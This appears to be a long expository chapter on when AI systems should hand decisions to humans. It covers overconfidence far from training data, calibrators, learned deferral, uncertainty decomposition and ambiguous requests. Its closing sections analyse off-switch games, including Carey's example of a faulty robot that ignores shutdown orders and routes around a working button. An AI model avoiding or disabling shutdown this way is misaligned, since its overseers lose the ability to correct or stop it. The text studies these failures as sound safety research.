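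Language models also usually include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks trained until their error stops falling, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In experiments with small ReLU networks, outputs continued in a straight line outside the training range without the layer and levelled off with it. The guarantee depends on how training sets the weights, because no single bound covers every set of weights that fits the training data equally well.

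Layer normalisation removes the guarantee that confidence tends to 1, but a bounded score can still produce very high confidence. With two classes, a lead capped at 10 allows a confidence of up to 0.99995, well above any threshold in the earlier examples.

### Fixes built into the network

One way to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs is to include some in training. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network when it assigned high confidence to any class for those images. In a stronger version, called adversarial confidence enhanced training, they first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then trained it to have low confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot be lower than 0.1 because there are ten classes.

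| Test images | Standard training | Noise added | Adversarial noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced confidence on noise and house numbers without increasing the error rate on CIFAR-10. It had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of objects. This is a serious weakness for handoff, since a deployed system is more likely to meet an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph than an image of pure noise. Adversarial training also raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but the theorem still applies, so scaling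 an input far enough can still produce high confidence.

Another approach adds a "none of these" class, which a handoff rule can treat as a request for review. An ordinary extra class doesn't solve the problem, because its score also grows linearly and may be lower than another class's far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) presents an extra class whose score grows faster. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the features in the network's last hidden layer. The extra score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of those features, so it eventually exceeds the others. For ReLU networks, under conditions like those of the original theorem, the researchers proved that almost every input is assigned to the extra class once it is far enough from the data.

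In the one-dimensional example, suppose the extra class scores 0.1x². At x = 10 it scores 10 and class B scores 19, so the network still chooses B with a confidence of about 0.9999. The extra class doesn't outscore B until about x = 19.5. The proof guarantees that the extra class eventually outscores B, but not that this happens close to the training data, so the researchers also trained the extra class on 300,000 random images.

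The experiments measured how many unfamiliar inputs a network accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of noise inputs multiplied by 10,000, and networks with the new class accepted none. Networks with an ordinary extra class were erratic, accepting on average from 0% to 100% depending on the dataset and the type of far-away input.

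The new extra class largely lost its advantage over an ordinary one on more realistic test sets. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 51.1% of unfamiliar images with no extra class, 5.7% with an ordinary one and 6.0% with the new one. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.2%, 27.5% and 25.9%. Both kinds of extra class are far better than none, but the CIFAR-100 networks that have one still accept about a quarter of unfamiliar images. The gain on realistic images seems to come mainly from the extra training images, since the two kinds perform almost equally well.

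### Handoff under changed conditions

These tests measure whether a network can recognise an unfamiliar input, but handoff should depend on whether the answer is wrong, and models often get unfamiliar cases right. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* was an early study of this problem in language processing. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model by present standards, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as news or trivia. It answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the others, depending on the dataset, so handing off every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers.

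The model's softmax confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A threshold that suits SQuAD therefore lets through too many errors on unfamiliar questions, and one strict enough for unfamiliar questions hands off SQuAD questions unnecessarily.

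Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a separate small model that predicts whether the answer is right. It used the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset, different from the unfamiliar one in the test.

| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
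|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on some unfamiliar data helped even when that data came from a different dataset than the test questions, though its ranking of answers was still far from perfect. It had almost no advantage over softmax confidence when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, so its main benefit was making scores comparable between the two groups. Strict grading also exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. In a sample of the calibrator's most confident answers that were marked wrong, taken from one pair of datasets, 62% were acceptable but differed from the official wording.

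More recent image models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs with artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. These encoders are networks that turn a picture into features for a small classifier. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, a rule that abstained when confidence was low still answered almost every case. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images didn't prevent this.

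The cause here may be almost the opposite of the one in the ReLU theorem. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced similar features for clear and cloudy versions of the same scenes, so the classifier's confidence changed little even though useful information was lost. These encoders also made confident errors on strongly altered images in about 14% of cases, compared with 6% for encoders trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

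### Learned deferral on medical images

Learning when to defer might avoid the problem of unreliable confidence. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared this approach with uncertainty thresholds on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. All seven methods used the same network design. Two learned when to defer: one trained the classifier and the deferral decision together, and the other added a small deferral network to an ensemble. The other five handed off cases whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They measured uncertainty with softmax, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network that learns a range for each weight, or SWAG, which samples networks from a distribution around the average of the weights reached during training.

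The researchers scored each method on the cases it kept, using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma. If a method hands off the right cases, this score rises as it hands off more. On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved at first, but one began to get worse at a handoff rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut and mostly handed off glaucoma cases, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network improved as expected, but Monte Carlo dropout got steadily worse.

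Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of noise or blur to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods, but noise did more damage. At the middle level, they found the following:

- Lowering the cost of deferral should make a system defer more, but the one-stage learned method sometimes deferred less.
- On noisy images, the two-stage learned method became less accurate on the cases it kept at every handoff rate, because it kept handing off images it had classified correctly.
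- Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as expected on noisy images. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that choosing a threshold would be impractical, since useful steps differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The study favours uncertainty over learned deferral, but its results support SWAG more than uncertainty methods in general. Softmax stopped behaving as expected on noisy images, and dropout failed even on clean ones. The comparison also covers only two learned methods and one dataset. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who compiled the *WILDS* collection of datasets with real changes between training and testing, warn that robustness to artificial corruption may not carry over to changes in real use.

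Results were worse in a test with a real change, in which the photographs came from a device absent from the training data. Every method's AUROC for telling glaucoma from healthy eyes fell, from 0.80–0.85 on the original test set to 0.41–0.61, not far from chance. The ensemble, which had the highest score on the original images, detected only 4% of the glaucoma cases. Wundram and Baumgartner considered further analysis of deferral meaningless at this level of accuracy. But a safe system would have handed off nearly all of these photographs, and the study doesn't report whether any method did.

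### Ranking can outlast accuracy

Confidence can remain useful even when accuracy collapses. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark the blood vessels in retinal photographs and hand off uncertain pixels. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the marked vessels overlap with an expert's markings. AUROC here measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above right ones. The last column shows how much the error rate fell for the pixels left after handoff.

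| Change to the images | Dice | AUROC | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong noise and blur, lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under the strong change, Dice fell by about three quarters, but the uncertainty still ranked pixels better than chance. Handoff lowered the error rate by a quarter, but the rate had been so high that the pixels the system kept were still not safe to rely on. Handoff helped least under the mild change, so its benefit didn't decline steadily as the change grew stronger.

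Natural changes did less harm. On two other collections of retinal photographs, one of them from children, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. The network probably made its errors there in the kinds of places where it was already uncertain, such as thin vessels and vessel edges. The study tested a single network design and had only 20 test images in the original collection, so it shows that ranking can stay nearly as accurate when the data change, but not how often this happens.

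Rabanser and Papernot, however, found that selective classifiers fell further below a perfect ranking as changes in the data became more severe. Their tests included tissue slides from a different hospital system.

### Thresholds set on familiar data

An organisation might tune its threshold so that 1% of automatic decisions are wrong. If a tenth of automatic decisions later involve unfamiliar cases and the system gets half of those wrong, the overall error rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. The original data puts no upper limit on the error rate for unfamiliar cases. Even a threshold with a statistical guarantee, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, has this weakness, because the guarantee assumes that the distribution of cases hasn't changed.

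Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured what happens when that assumption fails. They created six groups of artificial cases that differed in difficulty and set thresholds meant to guarantee that the error rate on accepted cases would exceed a chosen limit in at most 10% of trials. With the limit set at a 10% error rate and all six groups represented in the calibration data, one standard method never exceeded it in 100 trials. When they calibrated the same method on three groups and tested it on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 of 100. The share of cases it accepted hardly changed, at 64% and 62%, so monitoring the volume of handoffs would not have revealed the problem.

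A similar pattern appeared in recordings of industrial machines, where the task was to detect faulty sounds. With one scoring method, almost all the failures came from valves, the hardest machines to judge. With an error limit of 40%, the threshold failed in 63% of trials when valves appeared only in the test data, and in none of the other trials.

Zhou and Wang also tried a more cautious rule, which calculates a threshold for each known group and applies the strictest one to every case. In the artificial test, it reduced the number of failed trials from 27 to 1, but the share of cases handled automatically fell from 62% to 2%. Even this rule has no formal guarantee for a group that was missing from the calibration data.

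## Which kinds of uncertainty a human can resolve

A system with perfectly calibrated confidence can still hand off the wrong cases, because its confidence measures only its own chance of being right. Handing off a case helps only if the person who receives it is more likely to be right. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two photographs that are hard for a classifier. In one, an unfamiliar object is in plain view, and a person may well recognise it. In the other, something hides the object, so a person can't identify it either, and the best response is to take a new picture. The classifier could report the same confidence, say 0.6, for both.

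### When to pass a case to a second decider

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for choosing between two deciders. The paper studies cascades, in which a small model answers easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one, but the derivation also holds when the second decider is a person.

For a given case, let η₁ be the probability that the first decider is right and η₂ the probability that the second is. An error costs 1 and consulting the second decider costs c. The expected cost is 1 − η₁ if the first decides and (1 − η₂) + c if the second does. Passing the case on is cheaper when

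(1 − η₂) + c < 1 − η₁,

which rearranges to

η₂ − η₁ > c.

So the case should go to the second decider when that decider's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost c. When c is 0, this is Mozannar and Sontag's rule. The earlier threshold of 1 − e − c_r/c_w is the special case in which the reviewer has the same probability e of being wrong on every case.

The table shows four equally common kinds of case, with c at 0.05. In each kind, the AI's confidence equals its true probability of being right.

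| Kind of case | AI right | Reviewer right | Difference | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of an object new to the AI | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | reviewer |
| Blurred photo | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | AI |
| Object the reviewer often mistakes | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | AI |
| Familiar object | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 | reviewer |

The choices in the last column give an average loss of 0.24 per case. No confidence threshold can produce these choices, because three kinds of case have the same score. The best threshold hands off every case, with an average loss of 0.315, which is hardly better than the 0.325 from never handing off.

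Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and handoffs if sorting the cases by η₁ gives the same order as sorting them by η₁ − η₂. This is true when the second decider is equally accurate on every case, such as a reviewer who is always right. It is also true when the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, provided the reviewer's accuracy falls more slowly than the AI's.

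The condition can fail when the second decider is a specialist. In one experiment, a small network trained on all the ImageNet classes could pass photographs to a larger network. When the larger network had also trained on all the classes, taking its confidence into account added little. The researchers then made the larger network a dog specialist by cutting its training photographs of everything else to 4% and 2% of the original number. A rule based only on the small network's confidence passed it photographs of other things, which it classified poorly. Taking both networks' confidence into account clearly raised accuracy, because the system then passed on mainly dogs.

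Noisy labels cause a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Neither network could learn those classes, so the first had low confidence on their images and passed them to the second, which used extra computation but did no better.

A deployed system must decide whether to consult the reviewer without knowing the reviewer's answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, when the first model would be wrong and the second right. This worked better than relying on the first model's confidence in both the specialist and the noisy-label experiments, and the network learned not to pass on cases that the second model would also get wrong. But, like learning to defer, the method needs past cases with both deciders' answers, and the network can overfit. When the dog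 specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its mistakes were harder to predict, and one version of the network worked on its training data but not on new images. If the second decider's errors are unpredictable, such a network can do no better than the first model's confidence.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adapts Chow's rule to account for the expert's performance. It reweights the probabilities of the possible labels by how badly the expert would do on each, then applies the rule to the reweighted probabilities. The system therefore defers when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents that work over many steps. For them, the key quantity is how much a different action now would change the outcome, which can be small even when the run is likely to fail.

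### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether a reviewer can help often depends on the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the case and remains however much the model learns. For example, a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and no amount of study improves the prediction.

Now suppose a coin is equally likely to be either of two trick coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the first toss is again 0.5, but the doubt is mostly about which coin it is. If the first toss is heads, the chance of heads on the next rises to about 0.98. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more information. A person who had seen the coin before could predict the first toss well, which nobody can do for a fair coin.

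The confidence is 0.5 for both coins, so a handoff rule based on confidence treats them alike. Handing off only when the uncertainty is epistemic, not aleatoric, would be an improvement, but it could miss cases a human can resolve, because whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what information is available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate once a second is added. Human reviewers often have extra information of this kind. A doctor, for example, can examine the patient, while the model has only the scan. De Jong and colleagues warn that people may therefore do better than a model even when its uncertainty appears purely aleatoric.

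### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

The most common way to estimate the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

With two possible answers, it is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when both have a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the probabilities averaged over an ensemble's members is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

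total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement, which is the rest of the total, estimates epistemic uncertainty and is 0 when all members give the same probabilities. The table shows the calculation for three two-member ensembles answering a yes-or-no question.

| Members' probabilities of yes | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
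|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, on an unfamiliar input | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The ensembles in the top two rows both average 0.5, like the two coins, and only the split distinguishes them. The members at 0.99 and 0.01 can't both be right, so a knowledgeable reviewer may be able to settle the question.

The bottom row is the dangerous case for handoff because both members are confident and nothing in the split indicates a problem, so the system acts. Members with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence that they are right. The ReLU theorem increases the concern because it shows that each member's confidence can approach 1 far from the training data.

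A single disagreement score also does not show which answers are in doubt. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split the disagreement among the possible answers. Each answer's share is approximately the variance of its probability across members, divided by twice its average probability. Without this division, a rare answer's share would always be small, because an answer with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above about 0.01.

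The test used photographs of the back of the eye, sorted into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, two of them serious enough to need treatment. The measure of risk was how often the model classified a serious case as safe when it didn't hand the case off. Averaged over different handoff rates, risk was 34.7% lower when the model handed off cases by its uncertainty about the two serious grades than when it used total disagreement. A reviewer's time is more useful on a case that might be serious than on one where the model is uncertain between two grades that don't need treatment.

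### How well the split works

The entropy formula is exact, but its two parts may not match the two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites tests by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If the estimates rise and fall together, a system can't use them to tell whether a case needs a reviewer or a new photograph.

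De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone doesn't prove failure, because unfamiliar cases may also be noisy. So they varied one kind of uncertainty at a time. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 100% should change only the epistemic estimate, and randomly swapping labels should change only the aleatoric one.

The aleatoric estimate failed this test. On CIFAR-10, it rose as the training set grew, although the images were no less clear. On ImageNet, its correlation with errors caused by scarce data had a strength of 0.947, where 0 would be ideal. The disagreement estimate did much better on ImageNet, where its correlation with errors caused by label noise was only 0.015. But that ensemble was trained from scratch. When all the members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network, both estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the errors they should have ignored.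 Many deployed systems start from a pretrained model, so the low ImageNet correlation may not apply to them.

With two possible answers, the formula's total also can't exceed 1 bit. If every member gives 0.5 on an input unlike anything in training, the average entropy is 1 bit, which leaves 0 for disagreement. The result is the same as for a fair coin toss, even if an expert could answer at once.

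Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, also point out that models count their own systematic errors as noise. Suppose each network in an ensemble predicts a quantity and learns how far outcomes typically fall from its prediction. If the data have no noise but every network predicts 2 too low, each learns a noise variance of 4, and the networks agree. The split then classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although all of the error comes from the model.

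Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern with a curve that swings rapidly over part of its range, where the data have almost no noise. The ensemble missed the swings and overestimated the noise there, and its members disagreed little. If the rule were to hand off only cases flagged as epistemic, the AI would keep these, even though a better-informed decision-maker could correct them.

They also found that disagreement between ensemble members leaves out part of the epistemic uncertainty. The members of a standard ensemble train on the same data and differ only in random choices, such as their starting weights. To measure what this misses, the researchers drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than within the ensemble, because different samples of data lead to different predictions. The researchers recommend treating estimates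 of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge.

Researchers don't agree on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two, in which the probability of yes is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities left. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't include enough information to tell.

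*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) attributes such conflicts to the use of only two terms for many different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of an ensemble, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training.

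### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision and its costs. A system chooses an action a without knowing the true state z, and then suffers a loss ℓ(a, z). They define its uncertainty as the expected loss of its best action:

h = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)].

The value of new information is the expected reduction in h. The loss function determines which measure of uncertainty h is. If the system must predict a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If it must give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, h is the entropy.

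Suppose a wrong guess about a coin means a loss of 20, like the errors in earlier sections. Before any toss, the best guess has an expected loss of 10 for both the fair coin and the unknown trick coin. Watching one practice toss lowers the trick coin's expected loss to about 0.4 but leaves the fair coin's at 10, so the toss is worth about 9.6 for the trick coin and nothing for the fair one. With this calculation, we can distinguish the two coins without labeling their uncertainty.

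For a handoff, the new information is the reviewer's answer. If the system always adopts that answer, handing off saves 20 × (η₂ − η₁) on average. With a review cost of 1, handing off therefore lowers the average total cost only if η₂ − η₁ exceeds 0.05, which is the same condition as the two-decider rule.

This approach identifies the right quantity to estimate, but the estimate still depends on the model's own probabilities. For the ensemble whose members both give 0.99 on an unfamiliar input, the estimated expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so even a perfect reviewer appears to save at most 0.2, less than the cost of a review. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that uncertainty computed from a model can't show whether the model deserves trust, which has to be checked against outside evidence. They also found that, with little training data, the disagreement term could be a poor estimate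 of how much uncertainty more data would remove, even for very simple models with correct assumptions.

### Requests that a question can settle

Language-model agents can remove some uncertainty by asking the user a question. Kirchhof and colleagues use the request "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite a 2020 study by Min and colleagues that found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Sometimes even the task is unclear. If t stands for a task the user may have in mind, the probability of an answer y to a request x is

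P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) · P(t | x),

summed over the possible tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally likely and the model knows the right answer to each. Its confidence in either answer is 0.5, and one question to the user would raise it to 1. An expert who receives the same request without access to the user also has to guess, so η₂ equals η₁ and the handoff gains nothing. Only the user can settle the matter, and sometimes the user doesn't know either.

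The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit underspecified requests badly. The same uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible, if the agent will only ever have the conversation so far to go on, but epistemic, or reducible, if it can ask a question. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that underspecified requests need their own category, along with research on which questions to ask and when to stop asking. They accept that the older terms are still useful elsewhere, such as in choosing training data, as long as researchers define them.

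To use such a category, an agent has to distinguish an unclear request from a gap in its own knowledge. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that ordinary uncertainty scores for language models become much less reliable when the question is ambiguous. Some methods try to detect ambiguity by rewording a request in several ways and measuring how much the answers vary. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that answers also vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, even if the request is clear. It instead measures uncertainty over the possible interpretations before the model answers, which detected ambiguity better and took less computation.

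### Measuring what a supervisor adds

Many tests of handoff assume a perfect supervisor, so they reward a system for handing off cases that a real supervisor couldn't improve. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a supervisor helped. A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experiments used ten simulated household tasks, each with 50 starting situations. A stronger policy, trained on more demonstrations, stood in for the human supervisor.

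Both policies attempted every situation three times. The gain from a referral was the supervisor's success rate minus the first policy's, and it could be negative. The researchers scored each uncertainty measure on a scale where 0 means it did as well as referring situations at random and 1 means it did as well as the best possible order in hindsight.

Disagreement between two policies scored 0.48. Two measures that need less compute, which compare a situation with the training demonstrations using a single policy's internal features, scored 0.50 and 0.51. Two measures based on the entropy of the policy's language outputs did no better than random. But counting the demonstrations for each task scored 0.52, so the successful measures had mostly detected which tasks the policy was trained on.

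Within a single task, the best score was only 0.11. By then, the first policy had learned from some demonstrations of the new tasks, and 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same situation. A supervisor can't remove that randomness, which also hides the situations where a supervisor would help.

The researchers then changed the starting situations within each task, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. They had trained a new supervisor on these kinds of change. The best single-policy measure now scored 0.46 within tasks, and disagreement between two policies scored 0.40. The supervisor's advantage depended heavily on the change:

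- With the camera on the robot's wrist blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the first policy in none.
- With strongly reworded instructions, the rates were 58% and 13%.
- Moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally, so referral gained little.
- Mild image noise was detectable but harmless.
- With the target object partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the first policy.

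Across all the changes the researchers examined, those that were easier to detect tended to reduce the success rate more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But some changes that the best measure detected almost perfectly reduced it by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to when a supervisor will help.

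No human took part in the study. The supervisor had practised on the same kinds of change that appeared in the test, it started every attempt from the beginning, and calling it carried no penalty. A person who takes over from a robot halfway through a task has none of these advantages.

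## Uncertainty about what the human wants

An unclear request leaves the system unsure what a person wants rather than what the facts are, and this can happen with a clear request too. For example, an assistant may know exactly which files a clean-up would delete but not whether their owner still needs them. Once the assistant becomes confident about the owner's wishes, it no longer has a reason to ask, even if it is wrong.

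### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this situation as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action with a value of U to the human, which may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution. The robot's aim is to get the best result for the human, and it has three options:

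- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Without the human, the robot can only choose the option that looks better on average, which yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from letting the human decide is therefore

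G = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

G is never negative, because for every value of U the human's choice is at least as good as always acting or always switching off. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. If the robot expects acting to be worthwhile on average, the formula simplifies to

G = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which is the probability that acting does harm, multiplied by the average size of that harm.

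Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that U is negative is 0.31 and the average harm in those cases is about 0.64, so the gain from asking is about 0.20. The table shows how the gain changes with the standard deviation when the mean stays at 0.5. The robot should ask only if the gain exceeds the utility lost by asking, here 0.05, as with the cost threshold for confidence.

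| Standard deviation | Chance that acting does harm | Gain from asking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.57 | ask |
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 | ask |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 | act |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.000000005 | act |

All four robots expect the same average benefit from acting, so whether they ask depends only on how spread out their beliefs are. With these numbers, a robot stops asking when the standard deviation of its beliefs falls below about 0.53.

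A designer can't solve this by making every robot very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. More uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The human also has to know enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and shares its goals, if each has information the other lacks. For example, a human who doesn't know that a backup exists might stop a harmless deletion.

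### When the narrow belief is wrong

The robot with a standard deviation of 0.1 is right to act if its belief is well founded. But if U is really −3, the robot acts and the human loses 3, although asking first would have prevented this for a loss of 0.05. The robot used its own belief to calculate the gain from asking, and that belief made harm look almost impossible, so its calculation gave no reason to ask. An ensemble fails in the same way when its members agree but share a blind spot.

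*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who first sends a robot a set of preferences, such as "I prefer A to B". The robot uses them to estimate how much the human values each option, then acts, does nothing or defers to the human. The paper proves that if there is any penalty for deferring, a robot with no uncertainty about those values never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. This holds whether or not the robot's estimate is correct.

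They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 preferences, some of them mistaken. Robots that kept only a best estimate of the human's values never deferred, while those that kept a probability distribution over those values made close to the best decisions, even when the distribution was approximate.

A human might still step in without being asked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would be harmful, so it should change the robot's beliefs. In the off-switch game, if the robot is sure that the human is rational, even the robot with the narrow belief would conclude from a shutdown order that U is negative, and it would stop.

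The argument is weaker if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of shutdown decisions are wrong. The narrow robot initially put the chance that acting does harm at 0.00003%, and a shutdown order raises that estimate only to about 0.003%. The robot therefore concludes that the human has made a mistake and carries on.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any belief about U and any rate of human error. Under its model, if asking carries no penalty, the robot with a standard deviation of 1 should defer to anyone who decides correctly at least 78% of the time. The narrow robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer than about one mistake in 90 million decisions.

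### Errors that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover

A robot can be very unsure about some things and still fail to consider the possibility that matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows, and learns about that reward from the human's behaviour. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL.

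In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot treats θ as uncertain and can learn about it from the human's orders. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

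A shutdown button doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, so the faulty robot prefers to continue and ignores the order. The harmful combination, a sign error with θ = 1, occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the average result. Even if every other case had the maximum value of 2, the average would be −0.6, so no instructions from the human can make the robot worth using.

The earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the robot's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence. Carey's robot is uncertain about θ but certain about a wrong formula, so no order can correct the formula. The example proves that such failures are possible, but it assumes the 10% error rate, so it doesn't show how common they are.

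Carey also tested a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. The human could then get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action first, then ordering shutdown if the robot disobeyed. But if the faulty robot could take a route on which the button didn't work, it did so, and the average became negative again. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to avoid or remove it.

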